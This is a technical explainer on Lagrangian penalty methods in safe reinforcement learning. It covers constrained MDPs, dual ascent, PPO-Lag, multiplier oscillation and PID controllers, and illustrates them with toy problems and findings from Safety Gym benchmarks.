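# Lagrangian and augmented Lagrangian penalties in safe deep reinforcement learning, and how far they depend on tuning

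## Rewards, costs and limits: the problem these methods solve

Lagrangian methods train a reinforcement learning agent to collect as much reward as it can while keeping some cost, such as collisions per episode, under a limit a designer has chosen. They subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training. Augmented Lagrangian methods add a quadratic penalty on the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. Both ideas come from constrained optimisation, and researchers in safe reinforcement learning use the plain Lagrangian method as a standard baseline.

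The designer still has to choose the limit, the starting weight and how fast the weight changes, and published studies disagree about how much these choices matter. In their paper on the *Safety-Gymnasium* suite of simulated test tasks, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to their settings. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that cost stayed near the limit under most of the settings they tried in *CRAX*, a newer and much faster suite. Assessing this disagreement requires knowing what the agent is learning, what the limit applies to, and how each study defines a violation.

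### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with parameters θ. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return J_R(π) is the expected total reward over an episode in which the agent follows π. Training adjusts θ to increase J_R.

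The usual tool for this is the policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to move θ:

∇J_R(θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · A(s_t, a_t) ]

The first factor is the change in θ that would make the action a_t more likely in the state s_t. The second factor, A, is the advantage, which is the expected return after taking that action minus the expected return from the same state when the agent acts as usual. For example, if a robot's expected return is 12 points from its current state, but 15 if it turns left now, turning left has an advantage of +3. The gradient step then makes left turns more likely in that state. It makes actions with a negative advantage less likely.

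The agent cannot access these expectations directly, so a second neural network, the critic, learns to estimate them from experience. Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a cost critic, which predicts future cost in the same way.

Two algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. It divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that gathered the data, and clips that ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the value in Ji and colleagues' settings, raising a good action's probability from 0.30 improves the training objective only until it reaches 0.36, and lowering a bad action's probability from 0.30 helps only until it reaches 0.24. In those settings PPO makes up to 40 passes over a batch of 20,000 steps, then discards the batch and gathers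 a new one with the updated policy, an approach called on-policy learning.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), from 2018, is off-policy. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, including steps that much earlier versions of the policy took. Its critic takes both a state and an action as input, and its objective includes a bonus for randomness in the policy, which keeps the agent exploring. Reusing old steps lets SAC learn more from each one, but the average cost in the buffer can be far from the current policy's cost because the buffer holds the costs of past policies.

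### Adding a cost and a limit

The standard way to state the safety problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost, the cost return J_C(π) is the expected total cost over an episode, d is the cost limit, and the problem is:

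maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The violation g = J_C − d is positive when the policy breaks the limit and negative when it stays below it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this formulation as the field's standard, and most later work has adopted it.

One of their test tasks serves well as a running example. A small robot, Point, moves on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal, and as soon as it does, a new goal appears somewhere else. It earns reward for moving towards the goal and a bonus for arriving. The plane also contains hazards, which are circles on the ground that offer no physical resistance, so the quickest route often runs straight through one. Each time step inside a hazard adds 1 to the episode's cost. An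 episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so the robot may spend 2.5% of its time in hazards.

That 2.5% is an average over episodes. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps in a hazard in the tenth has a cost return of exactly 25, which meets the limit. The layout of hazards and goals also changes at random every episode, so a policy can be well under the limit on open layouts and far over it on crowded ones. A limit on the average is the wrong constraint where a single bad episode is unacceptable. Ray and colleagues list alternatives from earlier work: a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost passes some level, a cap on the mean cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or a separate limit in every state. Most of the experiments on Lagrangian methods still use the plain average.

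Definitions and measurements do not always match, either. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint to hold from every starting state, but they judge a trained policy by its mean cost over 128 evaluation episodes, which is a weaker test. Their definition also discounts future costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, but they compare the undiscounted sum with the limit. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a robot that spends a steady 2.5% of its steps in hazards has an undiscounted cost of 25 per episode and a discounted cost of about 2.5. An algorithm that compared the discounted cost with a limit of 25 would detect no violation until the robot was spending a quarter of its time in hazards.

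### Why a limit and not a fixed fine

A designer could skip the constraint and charge the robot a fixed fine for each step in a hazard. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the work of Ray and colleagues, explains the trouble with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. (That adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier.)

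Ray and colleagues point out that there is no way to check, before training, which penalty corresponds to a wanted level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue for using constraints across deep learning, give an example from outside reinforcement learning in which a systematic search for the penalty weight that would remove half of a network's parameters took seven full training runs. A limit also carries over from one task to another more easily than a penalty weight does, because it is in the same units as the cost.

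Ramirez and colleagues confine this argument to non-negotiable requirements, and accept that a penalty may suit a mere preference better. A limit also does not fix a badly designed cost function. If the cost omits some kind of harm, a policy can stay under a limit of 25 and still be dangerous. Ray and colleagues discuss this objection at length. They reply that a cost function can be learned from human data, just as a reward function can, and that a rule such as not striking people should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets.

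### The test suites

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, combines three robots (Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo) with three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Its unsafe elements are hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and wrong buttons. Each pairing of robot and task comes in three versions, with no, some or many unsafe elements, which makes 9 environments without constraints and 18 with them. The suite defines the costs, but users set the limit. Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their own experiments, and the same limit is used throughout the settings of Safety-Gymnasium and in CRAX. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) object that researchers often set the limit arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive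 it is for the task.

Safety-Gymnasium rebuilt Safety Gym in 2023 on physics software that was still supported. It added two robots, multi-agent tasks, camera-input tasks, and velocity tasks, in which a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. It came with its own collection of 16 algorithms. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is a separate library built to hold dozens of safe reinforcement learning algorithms in one framework. It includes PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, which are PPO and SAC with a learned multiplier on the cost, and many of the later experiments run on it.

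CRAX, from June 2026, runs the whole simulation on a graphics processor and offers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It does not always measure cost in the same units as the older suites. In some tasks the cost grows with how deep the agent goes into a hazard, so a cost of 25 need not mean 25 unsafe steps.

### Three meanings of "violation"

Papers use "violation" for at least three different quantities. The most common is final violation, meaning whether, and by how much, the mean cost of the trained policy exceeds the limit. Spoor and colleagues average the cost over the last 5% of training, while Tomilin and colleagues run separate test episodes after training. Ray and colleagues use final violation to rank agents, placing every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, whatever their returns. Applied strictly with a limit of 25, this rule would rank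 a robot with a cost of 24.9 and almost no reward above one with a cost of 25.1 and a high reward, so they allow for noise when they compare averages.

A second quantity is the share of training epochs (the rounds of data collection between updates) in which a run's cost is above the limit. Ji and colleagues use a similar measure in Safety-Gymnasium. They sort the costs seen during training into bands around the limit, such as "Strongly Unsafe" and "Safe", and compare how often each algorithm's costs fall in each band.

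The third is the total number of unsafe events during training, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports as cumulative safety violations. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate, the total cost divided by the total number of steps, because it can be compared across runs of different lengths. They count every unit of cost, including those within the limit, reasoning that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. In their setting, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just meets the limit. Even at that rate, the Point robot would spend 250,000 of its 10 million training steps inside hazards.

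The three measures can rank the same runs differently. The table shows three invented runs of 10,000 episodes each on the Point task, with a limit of 25.

| Run | Cost per episode during training | Final cost | Share of training above the limit | Total unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 24 throughout | 24 | 0% | 240,000 |
| Swinging | alternates between 0 and 50, ends on 50 | 50 | 50% | 250,000 |
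| Late learner | 100 for the first 3,000 episodes, then 10 | 10 | 30% | 370,000 |

The late learner has the lowest final cost of the three but the most unsafe steps in total. The swinging run and the steady run have nearly the same total, so the cost rate hardly distinguishes them, a weakness that Ray and colleagues acknowledge. The swinging run's final cost would have been zero if it had stopped one swing earlier. Some recent papers therefore report several measures. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, lists cost, violation rate and excess cost separately. However, *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmarks compare only the return and cost of the final policy.

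When training happens in a simulator, a robot that drives through hazards harms nobody, so only the final cost matters. On a physical robot, the total cost over training matters too. Adjusting the penalty cannot bring that total to zero if the agent starts with no knowledge of hazards, because it has to enter some of them to learn that they carry a cost. Ray and colleagues add that algorithms without a replay buffer, such as PPO, need to keep having unsafe experiences to continue learning from them.

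## How a cost limit becomes a penalty

PPO and SAC each maximise a single number, so neither can directly use a rule such as "at most 25 units of cost per episode". The Lagrangian method combines the return and the rule in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The term in brackets is the violation g. A policy over the limit loses λ points for each unit of excess cost, and a policy under the limit gains λ points for each unit it leaves unused.

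To see how this expression encodes the limit, imagine an opponent who sees the policy, then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. A designer who plays against this opponent will therefore reject every policy over the limit and take the one with the highest return among the rest. That is the original constrained problem, written as

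max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

This form is no easier to solve, because L drops to minus infinity as soon as a policy exceeds the limit. The Lagrangian method swaps the order:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of L(π, λ) ]

λ is now chosen first, so the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, which any standard algorithm can handle. With λ fixed, the term λd is a constant, so maximising L means maximising the expected total of r − λc, the reward at each step minus λ times the cost at that step.

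The swapped version is the dual problem, and its inner maximum, as a function of λ, is the dual function D(λ). D(λ) is never lower than the best return that the limit allows, because the best permitted policy has g ≤ 0, so its value in L is at least its return. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound. D is convex because it is the maximum of straight lines in λ, one for each policy, so a downhill search on D cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one.

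### A toy problem

Suppose the best return that any policy can achieve at cost c is 10√c, for c from 0 to 100, and the limit is 25. The best policy within the limit then has a cost of 25 and a return of 50. To reach it through a penalty, the agent maximises 10√c − λ(c − 25). Setting the derivative to zero gives 5/√c = λ, or c = 25/λ², for λ of at least 0.5. Below 0.5, the penalty is too weak to lower the cost, and the agent incurs the maximum of 100.

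| Fixed λ | Resulting cost | Return | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 39.1 | 62.5 | 51.3 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 17.4 | 41.7 | 50.8 |
| 2.0 | 6.3 | 25 | 62.5 |

The right multiplier is 1. Setting it 20% too low puts the cost 56% over the limit, while setting it 20% too high leaves almost a third of the allowed cost unused and reduces the return by a sixth. The right value is also hard to find by trial and error. Multipliers of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all give a cost of 100, which might suggest that the multiplier has no effect, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 halves the cost.

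The right multiplier here is 5/√d, but the designer could only know that by knowing the whole curve, which training is supposed to discover. The value also changes with the set-up, since a limit of 10 would need a multiplier of about 1.6 and doubling every reward would double the multiplier. Simulated robots show the same difficulty. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) tried to keep average motor torque below 25%. They found that a fixed λ of 0.1 left a swimming robot above the limit, at 32.8%, but held a running one to 13.9% with a reward of about zero.

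### The multiplier as a price

If the limit in the toy problem rises from 25 to 26, the best return rises from 50 to 50.99, a gain of almost exactly 1, which is the value of the right multiplier. In general, the return-cost frontier is the curve of the highest return attainable at each level of cost, and the right multiplier, λ*, is its slope at the limit. An agent penalized λ for each unit of cost will accept more cost as long as the next unit adds more than λ of reward, and it stops when the next unit adds exactly λ.

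λ* is therefore a price, in units of reward per unit of cost. Spoor and colleagues use the slope to judge how restrictive a limit is. Where the frontier is steep, tightening the limit slightly costs a lot of return, and where it is flat, tightening costs little. In the toy problem the price is 2.5 at a limit of 4 and about 0.56 at a limit of 81.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, tested whether a constraint's multiplier reflects how much the constraint reduces the reward. They trained a simulated agent to reach a goal past five obstacles, each with its own 99.9% safety constraint and its own multiplier. The lowest multiplier, 1.128, was for a round obstacle in the middle of the map that was easy to go around. The highest, 2.835, was for a rectangle near the goal that forced a long detour. When they removed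 obstacles one at a time and retrained the agent, removing the rectangle improved the reward most and removing the round obstacle improved it least, consistent with the multipliers. They also tried one fixed weight for all five obstacles, and found that the lowest learned value was unsafe, while the highest was safe but reduced the reward.

The price is zero when the limit does not matter. If the toy limit were 120, the agent could never reach it, and λ* would be 0. This is an instance of a general rule, complementary slackness:

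λ* · (J_C(π*) − d) = 0

Here π* is the best policy that meets the limit. Either the multiplier is zero or the cost equals the limit. So when the limit matters, the method's target is the limit itself, with no safety margin. Even a perfectly trained agent with a true mean cost of 25 would average above 25 in roughly half of all finite tests.

### Why the duality gap is zero

Swapping the order of max and min can change the optimal value. In general the dual problem gives only an upper bound on the best return, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. If the gap is positive, no choice of λ makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one. Papers on safe reinforcement learning use both orders, with Ray and colleagues putting the max first and Spoor and colleagues putting the min first. Both orders give the same value as long as the gap is zero.

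Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy is strictly under the limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition. The result is not obvious, because a policy's return is not a concave function of its action probabilities, and non-concave problems often have a gap.

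The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the share of time (discounted, so early steps count for more) that the agent spends in each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, a third exists whose shares are an average of theirs. If one policy has a return of 20 and a cost of 10, and another has a return of 60 and a cost of 40, then some policy has a return of 40 and a cost of 25. The frontier therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, which makes it concave.

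At any point on a concave curve, one can draw a straight line that touches the curve there and never falls below it. The slope of that line at the cost limit is λ*, and with that penalty, no point on the frontier has a higher Lagrangian value than the point at the limit. Slater's condition keeps the line from being vertical. In the toy problem, a limit of 0 would violate the condition, since no policy has a negative cost. The curve 10√c is infinitely steep at zero, so no finite penalty would hold the agent to that limit.

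The theorem covers a single environment with fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample for policies that must perform well under the worst of a range of possible transition probabilities. In that example, the duality gap is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants a guarantee that holds despite errors in the simulator therefore cannot rely on the zero-gap result.

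Neural networks need to meet a further condition. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can reproduce any policy to within an error ε, the loss from using it is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that multiplies the error by 100. They concede that most networks in the literature do not meet this condition, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a robot with a bell-shaped distribution over steering angles cannot split its choices evenly between passing a hazard on the left and on the right, because the average of the two is straight into the hazard. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a small gap for the policies people train, but does not prove that the gap is small.

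### Knowing the multiplier is not enough

Paternain and colleagues point out that the theorem also gives no procedure for finding λ*. Computing D(λ) for even one λ requires solving a reinforcement learning problem to its global optimum, which no algorithm guarantees for neural policies.

Even the exact λ* may not identify the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with an agent that moves between three places. From the middle it must go to one of the two ends, and from either end it can stay or return to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time at each end and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

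The constraints here are minimum requirements, so each multiplier acts as a bonus for each step spent at one end, while each step in the middle gives a reward of 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to the middle as often as it can. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to the corresponding end and stays there. If both are exactly 1, which is the correct value, every location gives the same reward, so training does not favor the policy that meets the requirements over any other.

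The same thing happens wherever the return-cost frontier has a straight stretch. Suppose it is straight between the two policies mentioned above, which have costs of 10 and 40. Its slope there is about 1.33. At any slightly lower λ, the optimal policy has a cost of at least 40, and at any slightly higher λ, it has a cost of at most 10. At exactly 1.33, all costs from 10 to 40 are equally good, so no fixed penalty reliably produces a cost of 25. This cannot occur in the original toy problem, because the frontier there curves everywhere.

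Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, while a constrained one often needs randomness to hit its limit exactly. Both facts can hold only if several policies tie at λ*. Spoor and colleagues describe the problem with λ fixed at λ* as equivalent to the constrained one. The two problems do give the same value for the best return, but when policies tie, an optimal policy for the first may not solve the second.

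In these cases, continually adjusting λ still gives good results on average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if λ keeps moving and the agent always follows the best policy for the current λ, its long-run behaviour meets the constraints and its return comes close to the best possible. Each individual policy may still break a constraint, so stopping at an arbitrary point does not guarantee a safe policy, as with the swinging run in the earlier table. They therefore give the policy λ as an extra input and keep updating λ after deployment.

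### Dual ascent

Since D is convex, a designer can find its minimum by repeatedly stepping downhill. The slope of D at a given λ is d − J_C, where J_C is the cost of the best policy for that λ. Stepping against the slope gives the standard update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·g)

The step size η sets how far λ moves for each unit of violation. The multiplier rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, and the max keeps it from turning negative and rewarding the agent for unsafe behaviour. This update is called dual ascent. (Some papers call it dual descent, because it moves downhill on D.)

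In the toy problem, with η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0, the first policy has a cost of 100. The violation is 75, so λ rises to 0.75. The agent retrains and its cost falls to 44.4, which raises λ to 0.94. The next costs are 28.0, 26.3 and 25.6. The updates bring λ close to the right value without the designer having to know the curve, but every policy along the way exceeds the limit.

Paternain and colleagues bound the number of updates this takes. The bound grows with the square of the distance between the starting value and the best multiplier, and shrinks as η grows. But a larger η also means the method is only guaranteed to end up within a wider range around the optimum, so the step size involves a trade-off even in their theory. Their guarantee also applies to D, not to the cost. In the toy problem D is nearly flat around its minimum, so at λ = 0.8 it is within 3% of its lowest value even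 though the cost is 56% over the limit.

Fully retraining the agent after every change in λ would be too slow for most tasks. Practical algorithms alternate between a small policy update (the primal step) and a small multiplier update (the dual step), which makes them primal-dual methods. Paternain and colleagues compared full optimization with this alternating approach on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When they solved for the best policy exactly in each round, the duality gap practically vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly and could only get close to zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. However, the experiment used only four possible moves and a policy stored in a table, a much easier case than a neural network steering a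 robot.

### One iteration of PPO-Lag

PPO-Lag, which Ray and colleagues used as a baseline for Safety Gym, applies this scheme to PPO. In the example settings from *Lagrangian Methods*, a tutorial for the OmniSafe library, training lasts 500 iterations of 20,000 steps each, or 10 million steps in total. On the Point task, one iteration runs as follows.

1. The agent follows its current policy for 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes, and records the reward and the cost of each step.
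2. The algorithm averages the total cost of the episodes. Suppose the average is 50. With a limit of 25, the violation g is 25.
3. It updates the multiplier. If λ was 0.5 and η is 0.01, the new λ is 0.5 + 0.01 × 25 = 0.75.
4. It estimates two advantages for every recorded action, A_R for reward and A_C for cost, with the help of the two critics. It then combines them into (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
5. It updates the policy with PPO's usual clipped objective, using the combined advantage, trains both critics, and discards the batch.

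The combination in step 4 follows from the gradient of the Lagrangian L, which is the gradient of the return minus λ times the gradient of the cost return. Applying the policy gradient formula to each part gives A_R − λA_C as the weight on each action. If the left turn, which has a reward advantage of +3, also leads to 5 more unsafe steps than usual, then at λ = 0.5 its combined advantage (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ) is (3 − 2.5)/1.5, or about +0.33, and training makes the turn more likely. At λ = 0.75 the combined advantage is (3 − 3.75)/1.75, or about −0.43, and training makes it less likely.

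Dividing by 1 + λ controls the size of the update without changing the sign of the combined advantage or the ranking of policies at a given λ. Without the division, a multiplier of 100 would make the cost part of the gradient 100 times larger, and the policy could change abruptly. With it, the weights on reward and cost sum to 1. They are equal at λ = 1, and at λ = 9 they are 10% for reward and 90% for cost. A high multiplier therefore works mainly by reducing the weight on reward. OmniSafe can also standardise the advantages before combining them. This changes their units, so λ is no longer the amount of raw reward that offsets one unit of cost.

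OmniSafe's tutorial describes updating λ after the policy, but its source code for PPO-Lag updates λ first, as in the list above. Both versions use the cost measured under the old policy, so the order only affects whether the policy responds to a new violation in the same iteration or the next one.

The choice of optimiser matters more. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another algorithm library, gives an example with a starting λ of 0.001, a step size of 0.035, a limit of 25 and a measured cost of 50. The plain rule would raise λ to 0.876 in one update. SafePO instead uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Adam's first step is about 0.035 whatever the size of the violation, so λ rises only to 0.036. If the violation stayed constant, λ would take about 29 iterations to reach 1. Multipliers in two papers that report the same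 step size can therefore move at very different speeds.

### Why the multiplier has to move slowly

Dual ascent treats the measured cost as the agent's response to the current penalty, but in PPO-Lag the agent has had only one batch to respond. If λ moves quickly, it will rise again before the policy has reacted to the previous rise, and it can go well past the right value. The convergence proofs avoid this by requiring the policy to learn on a faster timescale than λ, so that λ is almost constant while the policy adapts.

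Spoor and colleagues trace this arrangement to a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar, who proved convergence for an actor-critic method (one that trains a policy and a critic together) with a slowly changing multiplier. Tessler and colleagues brought it to deep reinforcement learning with Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which subtracts λc from the reward at every step and trains a single critic on the result. Because PPO-Lag's critics are separate, their estimates do not go out of date when λ changes.

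RCPO's proof places three conditions on the step sizes, η_λ for the multiplier and η_θ for the policy:

- The sum of each over all iterations is infinite, so that neither λ nor the policy stalls before reaching its destination.
- The sum of their squares is finite, so that noise in the estimates averages out.
- The ratio η_λ/η_θ tends to zero, so that the multiplier becomes ever slower relative to the policy.

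Step sizes of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy, where k is the iteration number, would satisfy all three. Under these conditions, RCPO converges to a policy that meets the limit, provided that every policy at a local minimum of the cost also meets it. This assumption rules out the agent getting stuck in unsafe behaviour that no small change improves. The proof does not show that the final policy has the best return available under the limit.

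Practical settings only approximate these conditions. SafePO's example uses a constant step size for λ, rather than one that shrinks. The separation of speeds comes mostly from how often each part changes. With 40 passes over 20,000 steps in minibatches of 64, the policy takes up to 12,500 gradient steps for each change in λ. But these steps all reuse one batch, and PPO's clipping limits how far they can move the policy, so the agent may still be far from its best response when λ changes again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that λ can drift away from its best value for this reason even if it starts there.

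If λ changes slowly, the agent can spend many iterations over the limit before the penalty takes full effect. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) conclude that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial, because λ may still permit an unsafe policy at any given moment.

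## Why the multiplier overshoots, and controllers that damp it

Dual ascent adds η·g to the multiplier λ after every batch, so apart from the floor at zero, λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past violations. When the policy first exceeds the limit, the sum contains few violations and λ is too low to push the cost down. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it is at its highest when the cost returns to the limit. It then pushes the cost well below the limit, and falls only as batches with cost below the limit reduce the sum.

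Suppose the cost in eight successive batches is 25, 35, 45, 35, 25, 15, 5 and 15, with a limit of 25 and η = 0.01. If λ starts at 0.8, it moves to 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8. It is lowest as the cost rises through 25 and highest as the cost falls through 25, so it lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues recorded the same lag while training Doggo, a four-legged robot, to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. Both the cost and λ kept swinging throughout training. Dual ascent is what control engineers call an integral controller, because it acts only on the running sum of past errors, which here are the constraint violations. This lag is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

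### How large a step the toy problem tolerates

A multiplier can overshoot even when the policy responds at once. In the toy problem from the previous section, the best return at cost c is 10√c, the limit is 25 and the right multiplier is 1. Suppose the agent retrains fully after each change in λ, so that its cost is always 25/λ². Near λ = 1, raising λ by 0.01 lowers the cost by about 0.5. If λ is too high by a small error e, the violation is about −50e, and the next update changes the error to

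e_next = (1 − 50η)·e

With η = 0.01 the error halves each round. Above η = 0.02 the factor is negative, so every update overshoots and the cost alternates between too high and too low, but these swings shrink as long as η is below 0.04. At η = 0.05 the factor is −1.5 and small errors grow. Because the cost responds less to λ as λ rises, the growth eventually stops, and the toy problem ends up alternating permanently between a cost of about 39 (λ = 0.80) and a cost of about 11 (λ = 1.49). The average cost is exactly the limit of 25, so an average over training shows no violation, although every second policy is more than 50% over the limit. The average return is 47.9 instead of 50 because the agent loses more return at a cost of 11 than it gains at 39.

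The bound of 0.04 assumes that the policy responds to the new λ before the next cost measurement. If the code updates λ after the policy, as OmniSafe's tutorial describes, the policy responds one round late and the bound halves to 0.02.

The bound also depends on the units. If the designer counts cost in units ten times smaller, the limit becomes 250 and the right multiplier becomes 0.1. Because the same violation is now ten times larger numerically and the right multiplier is ten times smaller, the bound on η falls by a factor of 100, to 0.0004. A step size of 0.01, which worked well before, is now 25 times too large. Multiplying all rewards by 10 instead raises the right multiplier to 10 and the bound to 0.4. A step size copied from another paper is therefore of little use without that paper's units of reward and cost.

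These bounds hold for the plain update, but many implementations use Adam. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, point out that Adam's first step depends only on the sign of the violation. Later steps depend on how the average of recent violations compares with their typical size, so the units of cost cancel out of the step. The right value of λ still depends on those units. SafePO's step size of 0.035 is small if the right value is 1, but about a third of it if the right value is 0.1. Adam also averages recent gradients, which adds a delay, so λ can keep rising for several iterations after the cost has dropped below the limit.

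### When the policy and the multiplier move together

In PPO-Lag the policy does not retrain fully between multiplier updates. To model this in the toy problem, let the agent adjust its cost c in small gradient steps of size α while λ moves in steps of size η:

change in c = α(5/√c − λ)
change in λ = η(c − 25)

Write x for the violation, c − 25. Near the solution, each extra unit of cost lowers the slope 5/√c by 0.02. Treating the steps as continuous and combining the two equations gives

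x″ + 0.02α·x′ + αη·x = 0

where x′ is the speed at which the violation changes and x″ is its acceleration. The same equation describes a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring, which pulls the cost back to the limit, and the middle term is the friction. Whether the weight swings depends on the damping ratio ζ, the friction as a fraction of the amount that would just prevent swinging:

ζ = 0.01·√(α/η)

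The cost settles without oscillating if ζ is at least 1, which here requires a policy step 10,000 times the multiplier step. John Platt and Alan Barr derived the general form of this oscillator in 1988, and Stooke and colleagues built on their analysis.

The damping comes from the curvature of the return-cost frontier. The number 0.02 measures how fast the extra return from one more unit of cost shrinks as cost rises. Where the frontier is straight, this number and the damping are both zero, so the oscillations never die out, however slowly λ changes. No fixed multiplier determines the right policy on these straight stretches either.

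A designer can add friction by making λ respond to the current violation as well as to the sum of past ones. If λ is the running sum plus K·g, the damping ratio becomes

ζ = ((0.02 + K)/2)·√(α/η)

The table shows the size of each swing relative to the one before, counting a swing above the limit and the next swing below it as two swings.

| Policy step ÷ multiplier step | ζ with K = 0 | Next swing | ζ with K = 0.08 | Next swing |
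|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 97% | 0.05 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 91% | 0.16 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 73% | 0.5 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 1 | none | 5 | none |

(The quadratic penalty in an augmented Lagrangian adds friction in a similar way.)

Common libraries give the multiplier a higher learning rate than the policy by default, although the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, found that the multiplier's rate is between 117 and 167 times the policy's in OpenAI's original Safety Gym code, OmniSafe and SafePO. The effective ratio is smaller because each library takes many policy steps for every multiplier step. It is also not directly comparable with the ratio in the table, because the policy's learning rate applies to network parameters and not to cost.

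### The PID multiplier

Stooke and colleagues took their remedy from industrial control, where PID controllers (for proportional, integral and derivative) are among the most widely used. Their multiplier is

λ = max(0, K_P·g + K_I·I + K_D·D)

- g is the current violation.
- I is the running sum of violations, with a floor at zero.
- D is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen.

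Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives dual ascent again, with K_I as the step size η.

The proportional term is the K term of the toy problem. It acts at once and disappears when the cost returns to the limit, so past violations don't affect it. It cannot replace the integral term, because the toy problem needs a multiplier of 1 at the limit, where the proportional term is zero. With K = 0.08 and no integral term, the cost would settle at about 35.5. The integral term supplies the lasting part of λ, and the floor keeps a long safe period from building up a negative sum that would delay the response to the next violation. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is climbing, even if it is still below the limit. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it does not impede the decrease.

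They tested these terms with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks, with cost limits from 25 to 200. On the hardest goal-reaching task for Doggo, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with four runs per setting. Without the proportional term, low values of K_I produced large swings in cost, and high values reduced the return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, the swings mostly shrank to noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1, so the workable values spanned a thousandfold range. On all four tasks, the proportional term also lowered the total violations over a training run, across a wide range of K_I below 0.1.

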